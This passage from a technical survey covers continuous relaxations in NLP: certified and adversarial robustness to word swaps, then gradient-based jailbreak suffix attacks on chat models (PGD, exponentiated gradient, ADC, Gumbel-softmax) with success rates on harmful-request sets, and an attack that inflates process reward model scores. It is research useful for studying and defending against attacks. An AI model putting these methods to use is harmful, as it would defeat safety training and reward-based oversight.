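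$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat x)\big) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i), \qquad H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}.$$

The KL term measures how far the prediction on the soft tokens $\hat x$ is from the prediction on the original text. The entropy $H$ is 0 when one word has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out, so subtracting it favours points near real words.

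In the triangle, suppose all three numbers start at 0, so each word has a weight of 1/3 and the entropy is 1.10. If the gradient of the KL term at that point is (2, 1), moving along it favours the substitute at (1, 0). Without the penalty, the gradient with respect to the three numbers is (−1/3, 1/3, 0), and a step size of 3 changes them to −1, 1 and 0. The weights become 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the entropy falls to 0.83.

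ASCC takes ten such steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient. It then trains the classifier and the word embeddings on the resulting soft tokens, without rounding these tokens to words.

The chosen settings, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 4$, make the penalty strong. Spreading the weight evenly over nine words at every position incurs a penalty of about 22 points, while turning a 99% confident prediction into a 99% confident prediction of the opposite label gains only about 18. The search should therefore end near real words most of the time. Dong and colleagues plotted 300 of the vectors it found for the word "actually", and with the penalty they lay close to real substitutes.

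### Results of hull training

The table gives percent accuracy on IMDB film reviews before any attack and under two attacks that search over real words. The attacks are a genetic algorithm and PWWS, the ranked greedy search.

| Training | LSTM, no attack | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, no attack | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
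| Swaps chosen by gradient | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network, and a CNN is a convolutional network. These robust accuracies were the best of their time, but they don't isolate the effect of the set's shape because the training methods also differ. The box method trains on a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, whereas the ball and hull methods train on the worst point that a gradient search finds.

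*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) later found a different order for the CNN. Under the genetic attack, box training reached 76.0% and hull training 75.5%. For the LSTM, hull training kept its lead, with 76.8% against 67.8% for box training.

Results on BERT vary more. Dong and colleagues raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. In Bouri and Saoud's table, a hull-trained BERT has 87.8% ordinary accuracy but only 19.4% under TextFooler. The two studies used different attacks and different trained models, so the gap between 70.2% and 19.4% has no single clear cause.

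Removing the entropy penalty shows how much hull training depends on it. For the CNN on film reviews, accuracy changed as follows:

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | No attack | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 76.8 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| 15 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 |

Without the penalty, the search can use the whole hull, and accuracy under PWWS is 14 points lower than at $\alpha = 10$. This casts some doubt on the claim that the hull is optimal, since training works better when the search avoids most of its interior. On SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty raised accuracy by only 1.4 points under PWWS and 2.9 under the genetic attack.

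Much of the robustness came from the embeddings. ASCC updates the vector of every substitute in proportion to its weight, so training can reduce the worst-case loss by moving the vectors of similar words closer together, which shrinks the hull. When Dong and colleagues froze the trained vectors and used them in an LSTM with no other defence, it reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for ordinary GloVe vectors.

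At the extreme, giving all linked words the same vector would reduce each hull to a point. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that groups words this way is fully robust to the listed swaps, but Dong and colleagues report that it gets only 71.3% of film reviews right.

### Interval bound propagation

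Gradient search over the hull gives no guarantee. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives up some precision to get one. It puts a box around each substitution set, then computes a range for every unit of the network, layer by layer:

- For a weighted sum, the upper end uses the top of each input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative.
- For ReLU and other functions that never decrease, IBP applies the function to both ends.
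- For a product of two quantities, the extremes are among the four products of their ends.
- For a softmax, an entry is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all the others are at the bottom.

The lower ends follow in the same way. The last range gives an upper bound on the loss, and if the label is still correct at that bound, the text is certified.

The bound can be loose for two separate reasons. In the triangle example, suppose a classifier computes $u = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $r = \max(0, x_1)$, and its score is $u - 0.5r$.

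| Set or method | Highest score |
|---|---|
| The three real words | 1 |
| Hull | 1 |
| Box | 1.5 |
| IBP on the box | 2 |

The box contains (1, 1), where the score is 1.5. IBP then combines the largest $u$, which is 2, with the smallest $r$, which is 0, although no point in the box has both. If the classifier errs only when the score exceeds 1.2, it is safe, but IBP can't prove that.

Huang and colleagues avoid some of this loss by computing the ranges in the first layer from the substitutes themselves. A weighted sum reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the hull, so checking the corners is enough. In the example, $u$ and $r$ both range from 0 to 1, and the bound on the score is 1, the true maximum. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary intervals.

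They also handle a limit of $\delta$ changed words, which neither a box nor a product of hulls represents well. They take every text with a single swap, move it $\delta$ times as far from the original in embedding space, and use the convex hull of these points and the original. This hull contains every text with $\delta$ swaps, because each is the average of $\delta$ of the stretched points. Suppose there are two words with one substitute each, and at each position 0 is the original word and 1 is the substitute. With one swap allowed, the set is the same triangle as before, and it excludes (1, 1), where both words change. With two swaps allowed, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the area is 2, twice that of the box, because the set includes points beyond the real substitutes. Stretching is therefore useful mainly when few of a text's words may change.

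Jia and colleagues used IBP to certify 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. IBP is therefore fast enough to use during training, where they minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound. Each pass through the data takes two to four times as long as in standard training. They also enlarge the boxes gradually, because starting at full size lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by about five points.

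The orientation of the embeddings matters in practice too. Jia and colleagues pass each word vector through a trained layer before computing the box, so training can rotate the vectors to align better with the box's axes. When they removed that layer or computed the box before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

### Checking the bounds by enumeration

Huang and colleagues measured the true robust accuracy of small convolutional classifiers by testing them on every allowed version of each text. This took up to 5,136 runs per text for three synonym swaps and up to 1,436,026 for three typos. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Adversarial" training uses HotFlip, the gradient-guided attack also used in the fourth column.

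| Texts and changes | Training | No attack | HotFlip | All versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, three typos | Standard | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Short reviews, three synonyms | Standard | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News, two typos | Standard | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
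| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The last two columns differ because HotFlip missed some successful attacks. After adversarial training against typos, HotFlip missed successful attacks on 49% of the reviews, so a model can learn to resist one search method and still be easy to fool. With synonyms, which allow far fewer versions of each review, the difference was about two percentage points.

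The looseness of IBP is the difference between the true robust accuracy and the share of texts that IBP verifies. Huang and colleagues found that it was very large for models trained without IBP but small for models trained with it, and on news the two figures were nearly equal. They suspected that the bound was loose because substitutes were far apart in the embedding space, and tested this with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. With these vectors, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples.

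For longer texts, only lower and upper limits on the true accuracy are available. For Jia and colleagues' CNNs on IMDB, they were:

| Training | Certified | Under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The bound for the IBP-trained network is wrong for at most 0.8% of the reviews. For the network trained on random substitutions, the bounds leave robustness undetermined on almost all reviews. However, training for a tight bound reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

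A certificate covers only the listed substitutes. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, PWWS reduced the accuracy of a box-trained CNN to 69.5%, below the certified 74.2%. The two figures are compatible because the attack skipped the language-model filter and so could choose from more words.

Enumeration also shows that synonym swaps are a comparatively mild edit. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) reports the exhaustive accuracy of models tested on duplications and synonym swaps together. For its two best training methods, raising the limit on synonym swaps from one to four lowered accuracy by about two points, while raising the limit on duplications by the same amount lowered it by 17.4 and 11.4 points.

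### Bounding the model's sensitivity

Another approach is to limit how strongly the model reacts to any change in its input. Bouri and Saoud define a Growth Bound Matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, in absolute value, everywhere in the allowed region. Changing the input by $\delta$ then changes output $i$ by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

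In the box from the previous example, the score's derivatives are 0.5 and 1, so swapping the original word for the substitute at (1, 0) changes the score by at most 0.5. Training adds the sum of all entries of $M$ to the loss as a penalty, which requires no list of substitutes or inner search. One pass through IMDB with an LSTM took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

In Bouri and Saoud's IMDB results, the LSTM reached 84.3% accuracy under one particle-swarm attack, compared with 67.6% for IBP training. They report the 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", but it only measures accuracy under that attack, and PWWS lowered the same LSTM to 76.8%. The inequality could in principle yield a certificate, but their matrices describe only a single step of a recurrent network or a single convolution with pooling. Certifying a whole classifier would require chaining the bounds through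 every remaining step and layer.

Sensitivity bounds can also cover insertions and deletions, which a product of hulls can't represent because these edits shift every later word. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how much one such edit can change the output of a convolutional classifier. If each edit can reduce the correct label's lead by at most 1, a lead of 2.5 is safe against any two edits. The certificate needs only one run of the model, but on a news dataset it covered 38.80% of texts for one edit and 13.93% for two.

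### Certificates for transformers

Attention makes intervals harder to control because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the text. If $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most $x$ and also at most $y$. An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two bounds. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0.2$, the first bound gives 1 and the second gives 0.2, the true product. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two bounds and obtains tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks with small sentiment classifiers. However, it certifies a ball around each embedding, not a list of substitutes.

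More elaborate bounds can be worse than simple ones. CROWN bounds each unit by linear functions of the input, while plain interval bounds use constants. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* found that CROWN did worse than plain intervals in layer 1 of GPT-2 small.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves a surprising result about a single attention head. Finding the worst case over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens, but finding it over a list of substitutes is easy. A head gives each position a weight and outputs the weighted average of the positions' values, here read as single numbers. Suppose the choice of words gives these options, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1:

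| Position | Original word | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weight 1, value 0 | weight 3, value 1 |
| 2 | weight 1, value 2 | weight 4, value 1 |

An output above $t$ is possible exactly when some choice of words makes the sum of weight × (value − $t$) positive. Each position contributes to this sum separately, so the best word can be chosen at each position independently. For $t = 1$, the best contributions are 0 from the substitute at position 1 and 1 from the original at position 2. These words give an output of $(3 + 2)/4 = 1.25$. For $t = 1.25$, the best contributions are −0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 0, so 1.25 is the maximum. All the weights also depend on the word at the query position, which is compared with the others. If that word can change too, the search runs once for each of its options.

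Relaxing the words to a box makes an easy problem hard for this small component, because the query and the other positions then vary continuously and are multiplied together. The result doesn't extend to a whole transformer, because after the first layer each position's vector depends on the entire text. For continuous perturbations, Ataei gives a certificate that was tighter than CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

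### When every token is allowed

In a suffix attack, the substitution set at each position is the whole vocabulary, and a soft token can be any point in its convex hull. When the set is a short synonym list, such as nine words with 300-dimensional vectors, each point in the hull normally comes from only one mixture of the words. But with 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional embeddings, many different mixtures can produce the same soft token. The model's output depends only on the resulting vector, while rounding picks the token with the largest weight, so two searches that reach the same vector can return different texts.

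## Optimising token probabilities directly

At each position, the attacker can give every token in the vocabulary a probability, optimise these probabilities, and then round to the most probable token. But the probabilities that score highest on the attack objective are usually spread over many tokens, and the text made of the most probable ones may work far less well. These methods differ mainly in how they push the probabilities towards single tokens.

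### What the model receives

The relaxation replaces each one-hot vector with a point $p_i$ of the probability simplex over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the soft token

$$z_i = \sum_{v \in V} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

in place of a real token's embedding. In the four-word vocabulary, probabilities of 0.5 for "film" and 0.5 for "dull" give the vector (0.1, 0.25). The rest of the network runs as usual. With 20 suffix positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, the search adjusts 640,000 probabilities.

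The derivative of the objective with respect to $p_i(v)$ is $g_i \cdot e_v$, which GCG also uses to shortlist swaps. A search over probabilities instead uses this derivative to update the probabilities in small steps, at all positions at once.

The idea is older than attacks on chatbots. Hoang, Haffari and Cohn (2017) used it in *Decoding as Continuous Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* to look for the most probable translation of a sentence. For almost every sentence, the rounded translation had the same loss as the relaxed one. Searches did well when they started from the output of an ordinary translation method, but ended at much worse solutions when they started from equal probabilities for all words. This is a limitation for attackers, who usually have no good text to start from.

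### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) from images to language models. They minimise the loss on the target, which is the negative of the attack objective. Each step has five parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every probability and take a step against it.
2. Project the result at each position back onto the simplex.
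3. Apply an entropy projection, which concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens.
4. Take the most probable token at each position and run the model on the resulting text.
5. Save this text if its loss is the lowest so far.

The next step continues from the soft tokens, not from the rounded text. At the end, the search returns the best text it saved. Because the search measured that text's loss on real tokens, a large rounding loss can waste steps but can't make the final result look better than it is.

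Suppose one position can hold three tokens with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss is (−4, −1, 3). A step of size 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), which sums to 1.2 and contains a negative number. The simplex projection finds the nearest valid distribution by subtracting one threshold from every entry and setting anything negative to zero. If $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the entries in descending order and $\rho$ of them stay positive, the threshold is

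$$\psi = \frac{\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_\rho - 1}{\rho}.$$

For the two largest entries, the threshold is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and both exceed it. Including the third would lower the threshold to 0.07, which −0.2 doesn't exceed, so that token gets zero. Subtracting 0.2 from the two largest entries gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

The algorithm printed by Geisler and colleagues seems to be missing the brackets around "sum − 1". As printed, it would compute 1.4/2 − 1 = −0.3 and return (1.2, 0.8, 0.1), which isn't a distribution. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013) gives the formula with the brackets. Sorting the vocabulary once per position takes most of the computation.

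Subtracting the same amount from every entry sets small probabilities to zero, which makes the solution sparse. A removed token can return quickly. If the next gradient is (0, 0, −5), a step size of 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), and projection turns this into about (0.53, 0.13, 0.33).

### The entropy projection

To concentrate the probabilities further, Geisler and colleagues limit the Gini index,

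$$1 - \sum_v p(v)^2,$$

which is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution differ. It is 0 for a one-hot vector and 0.5 for two equally likely tokens. For (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 0.42.

Suppose the Gini index can be at most 0.3 and the current distribution is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The projection moves the distribution directly away from the point where all the remaining tokens are equally likely, here (0.5, 0.5, 0). Distributions over these two tokens with a Gini index of 0.3 are $\sqrt{1 - 0.3 - 1/2} \approx 0.447$ from that point. The current distribution is 0.283 away, so the projection multiplies its distance by 1.58, giving about (0.82, 0.18, 0).

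The printed test for when to do this looks reversed. It leaves distributions within the radius unchanged, so (0.7, 0.3, 0) wouldn't move, but it would pull the more concentrated (0.95, 0.05, 0) back to (0.82, 0.18, 0), which is the opposite of the stated purpose.

With more than two tokens, the outward move can leave the simplex. The result then needs another simplex projection, which may undo part of the move. Starting from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), one application gives about (0.60, 0.40, 0), with a Gini index of 0.48, and a second gives (0.82, 0.18, 0). Geisler and colleagues accept this because the search repeats the projection at every step, and more elaborate versions didn't improve their results.

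They also relax the length of the suffix. Each token gets a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention other positions pay to it, before the attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If two tokens with $m = 1$ would each get half the attention, lowering $m$ to 0.5 for one of them reduces its share to one third and raises the other's to two thirds. At $m = 0$, a token gets no attention from other positions, which effectively removes it from the suffix.

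The attack uses Adam instead of plain gradient steps. It tightens the entropy limit gradually at first, then loosens and tightens it in cycles. If many steps pass without producing a better text, it restarts from the best one found.

### How it compared with GCG

Geisler and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen prompts from the harmful requests collected by Zou and colleagues. They compared it with GCG and with GBDA, which optimises token probabilities through random samples. On Vicuna 7B, they measured:

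| Attack | Success after 60 seconds per prompt | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD completes almost a hundred times as many steps as GCG in the same time, but each step takes much less computation. In 60 seconds, GCG completes about 18 steps, which test about 4,600 candidate texts if each step uses the reported batch size of 256. PGD completes about 1,700 steps in that time. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass on soft tokens and a forward pass on the rounded text, for a total of about 5,100 passes. PGD's speed is an average over 25 prompts attacked in parallel, so a single prompt advances by only about one step a second.

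PGD's lead over GCG is four prompts out of 100, which is too small to rank the two. Geisler and colleagues also tried 128 random settings for PGD on Vicuna, using 50 of these prompts, so some of the lead may come from tuning. They claim that PGD is up to ten times faster than GCG at reaching the same target probability, which they also measured on two Falcon models. PGD's lead over GBDA is much clearer, since they tuned GBDA with even more settings.

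The entropy projection contributed little by itself. The average loss was 0.092 with neither the entropy projection nor the variable length, 0.085 with the variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. These losses correspond to target probabilities of roughly 91%, 92% and 92.5%. The standard errors, from 0.009 to 0.014, are as large as the differences between the losses. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

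For one prompt on Falcon 7B Instruct, Geisler and colleagues counted the tokens with non-zero probability and found that PGD narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. Ten options at each of twenty positions still make $10^{20}$ texts, and taking the most probable token at each position selects only one of them. The rounded text sometimes took many steps to improve, which is why they consider discrete prompts much harder to find than relaxed ones.

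### Multiplying instead of projecting

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, replace the gradient step and simplex projection with a single multiplicative update:

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v) \;\propto\; p_i(v)\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\, G_i(v)\big),$$

where $G_i(v)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $p_i(v)$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. From (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with the same gradient (−4, −1, 3) and a step size of 0.1, the factors are 1.49, 1.11 and 0.74, and the result is about (0.59, 0.35, 0.06). PGD would already have removed the third token.

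Hoang and colleagues had already used this update for translation, where it converged in about 50 steps, compared with 150 for gradient steps on a softmax. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) combined it with one-hot vectors in the forward pass, so the model received only real tokens as input, much as in PEZ.

One argument for multiplicative updates is that they suit probabilities better than Euclidean distance does, which *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) calls a poor match. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is the same Euclidean change as raising one from 0.0001 to 0.0101, but the second makes the token 101 times as likely. That matters if the goal is a good distribution. An attacker wants a single token, however, and the exact zeros that Euclidean projection produces are useful for that.

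The multiplicative update never sets a token's probability to exactly zero, and it concentrates probability on one token only if that token keeps having the lowest derivative. If one token's derivative is lower than another's by 1 at every step, then with a step size of 0.1 the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 148 in 50 steps. If the loss is lowest at a mixture of tokens, the update settles on that mixture.

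Biswas and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss. Leaving out constants, the additions at each position are

$$-\tau H(p_i) \;-\; \tau \log \max_v p_i(v),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the weight $\tau$ grows from 0.00001 to 0.001 during the search. The second term penalises a low top probability, so it favours one-hot vectors. The first rewards entropy, which spreads the probabilities out. Their paper presents both terms as promoting sparsity, although a longer version, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), correctly describes the entropy term as smoothing.

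The two terms partly cancel. For a one-hot vector, both are zero. For (0.7, 0.3, 0), the entropy is 0.61 and the negative logarithm of the top probability is 0.36, so the sum is $-0.25\tau$, better than the one-hot vector's. With 32,000 tokens, the sum is lowest when the leading token has a probability of about 12% and the others share the rest equally. Together, the terms therefore help a token gain probability when the spread is even but hinder it later. Biswas and colleagues found that top probabilities rose markedly when they added both terms, but they didn't test the second term alone, which might have worked better.

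The paper proves that the basic update converges to a critical point if the steps are small enough and the loss is sufficiently smooth. It notes that the proof doesn't cover models with ReLUs or the Adam version used in its experiments. A critical point can also be a poor solution. In the earlier two-position max-cut example, the derivatives for both tokens are equal at the even split, so the update stays there. Convergence also doesn't limit how much worse the result gets when the probabilities are rounded to discrete tokens.

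In their tests on 200 harmful requests, with 20 suffix tokens and the same number of steps for every method, the success rates were:

| Model | GCG | PGD | Free embeddings, rounded at the end | Multiplicative update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 50.5% |
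| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 45.5% |

GCG uses far more computing time for the same number of steps, so the percentages understate the multiplicative update's advantage over it. The comparison with PGD is weaker evidence. Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD because Geisler and colleagues hadn't released their code, and differences in tuning could explain much of the gap. Under a stricter threshold for success, GCG was ahead on MPT, with 42% against 39%.

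The median loss during these attacks fell to nearly zero within 200 steps on every model, yet most attacks on Llama-2 failed. Rounding the suffixes to discrete tokens may have undone much of the improvement. It is also possible that making the target likely was not enough to get a full answer, since the target is only the opening.

### Tightening as the loss falls

A fixed schedule may force the probabilities towards single tokens before the search has found anything useful. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead ties this pressure to the search's progress. Its method, ADC, starts from random distributions over the whole vocabulary. After each gradient step, it keeps only the $S$ largest entries at each position, sets any negative ones to almost zero, and divides the entries by their total. For example, (0.9, 0.5,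 −0.2) becomes about (0.64, 0.36, 0) when $S = 2$ and (1, 0, 0) when $S = 1$.

The number $S$ depends on how well the soft tokens currently work:

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model predicts wrongly}).$$

When the model mispredicts eleven target tokens, $S$ is almost 60,000, so it places no restriction on a vocabulary of 32,000. With three mispredicted tokens $S$ is about 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a real token. If lowering $S$ makes the model mispredict more target tokens, $S$ rises again and the restriction loosens.

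Hu and colleagues also write $S$ as the exponential of the loss, which is a different rule from the exponential of the count. Their example has $S = 1.2$, which a loss of 0.18 can produce but a count can't, since the two smallest values from the count are 1 and 2.72. For 20 positions, $S = 1.2$ means that four randomly chosen positions keep two tokens and the other sixteen keep one.

To see whether the adjustment matters, they compared it with fixed values of $S$ on 520 harmful requests:

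| Tokens kept per position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adjusted to progress | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Limiting mixtures to three tokens was still too loose a constraint for Llama-2, presumably because the search relied on mixtures that no text could reproduce, but it worked almost perfectly on Vicuna. A fixed sparsity level therefore has to suit the model, while the adaptive rule worked on both.

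The optimiser matters just as much. ADC uses momentum, adding the current gradient at each step to 0.99 times the running total of past gradients. Without momentum, its success rate fell to 4.0% on Llama-2 and 11.9% on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient at a single sparse point provides little information by itself.

Producing an exact string is a harder test. Hu and colleagues tried it on 574 strings, running ADC from 16 starting points, which took 93% as much computation as GCG. They also tried running ADC from eight starting points and then improving the best result with 100 steps of GCG, which took 67% as much computation as GCG alone.

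| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

On Llama-2, ADC alone did worse than GCG, but combining the two did much better than either. The continuous search seems to be good at finding a promising region but poor at choosing the last few exact tokens, where testing real swaps is more reliable.

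### Why small probabilities can get stuck

Many methods, including ASCC for substitution sets, keep the probabilities valid by computing them as a softmax of unrestricted numbers. Hu and colleagues avoid this because the gradient for each number is proportional to the token's current probability. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and a derivative that is better than the average by 3. Plain gradient descent on the unrestricted numbers, with a step size of 0.1, would need more than three million steps to make the token likely. The multiplicative update would need about 46, and the simplex projection could do it in a few.

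But the softmax can work well with a suitable optimiser. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) uses it in SODA, a method for the harmless task of recovering a hidden input from the probabilities a model computes after reading it. SODA uses Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full step. SODA also shrinks every number it is optimising by 10% per step, so a preference that the gradient no longer supports loses about 88% of its strength in 20 steps. Every 50 steps it clears Adam's record of past gradients, and every 1,500 steps it starts again from random numbers.

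The puzzle is a good test of search because the experimenter knows that a solution exists and can recognise it. On 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens, with a model of 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% exactly. PEZ recovered 14.1% and GCG 11.8%, even though Skapars and colleagues gave GCG a similar amount of time. SODA found every three-token input but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs.

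The probabilities were useful because they made other techniques possible, and the relaxation alone doesn't explain this result. When Skapars and colleagues kept the softmax but removed the shrinking, the resets and a change to Adam's early steps, the success rate was 23.4%, compared with 24.6% for a search over free embeddings, which uses no probabilities. Removing only the shrinking from the full method lowered its success rate to 20.0%.

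### Raising an entropy penalty

The entropy penalty in ASCC has a fixed weight. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, raise the weight during the search. They attack process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution, by looking for tokens that make flawed solutions score highly. The search maximises

$$R - \lambda \sum_i H(p_i),$$

where $R$ is the average score and $\lambda$ grows from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. They combine this with Gumbel-softmax sampling.

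Suppose the mixture (0.7, 0.3, 0) scores 0.90 and the best real token scores 0.85. The mixture's entropy is 0.61, so at first the penalty is only 0.00006 and the mixture still scores higher. At the end the penalty is 0.061, which lowers the mixture's total to 0.84, below the real token's score. A large weight from the start would be risky because the penalty pushes towards whichever token has the highest probability, and early on that may be due to chance.

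Optimising 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions raised the score of a small model, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the score on eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. On the larger Skywork-7B, the best result was a rise from 0.29 to 0.35, with 50 tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 100 tokens lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model resists optimisation because it scores a solution by its worst step, and raising one step's score can lower another's. But a failed search would produce the same result. Scoring by the worst step also makes the search harder, even if good tokens exist, because the gradient comes from only one step of each solution at a time.

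## Gumbel-softmax and sampled tokens

An attacker can sample texts from the token probabilities instead of rounding them to a single text. The attacker then searches for a distribution whose samples tend to fool the model, and finishes by sampling texts from it and testing them. As proved earlier, the average score over such samples has no relaxation gap, so searching over distributions loses nothing in principle. Getting a gradient is difficult, however, because a tiny change in the probabilities almost always leaves the sampled token unchanged.

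### Gumbel noise

The Gumbel-max trick samples a token by adding random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the highest total. The noise is $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 separately for each token, so $g$ has a Gumbel distribution. This procedure picks each token with exactly its original probability, while keeping the source of randomness separate from the probabilities.

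Picking the highest total still has no useful gradient. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax, so every token gets a share of the sample:

$$y_v = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p(v) + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big((\ln p(w) + g_w)/\tau\big)}$$

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, introduced this formula independently. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Here is one draw for three words from the earlier vocabulary, with the same noise at two temperatures:

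| Word | Probability | Noise | Total | Share at $\tau = 2$ | Share at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.21 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The noise makes "plot" win this draw, although "film" is more probable. At the high temperature, the model receives the soft token (0.19, 0.56), which is far from every word's embedding. At the low temperature, it receives (0.12, 0.98), which is close to the embedding of "plot", (0.1, 1.0).

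Dividing by the temperature doesn't change which total is highest, so rounding a sample gives each token with its correct probability at any temperature, as Maddison and colleagues prove. The temperature affects only the model's input during the search.

### What the temperature trades

A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but of the wrong objective. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) states that the gradient is unbiased for the average score over soft samples but biased for the average over discrete ones.

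Suppose a soft token with share $y$ of token A and $1-y$ of token B scores $4y(1-y) + 0.2y$. Token A alone scores 0.2 and token B alone scores 0, so the attacker should always choose A. But an even blend scores 1.1. At a Gumbel-softmax temperature of 1, the search settles on a probability of only about 0.56 for A. That probability rises to about 0.75 at a temperature of 0.1, and to the correct value of 1 at 0.01.

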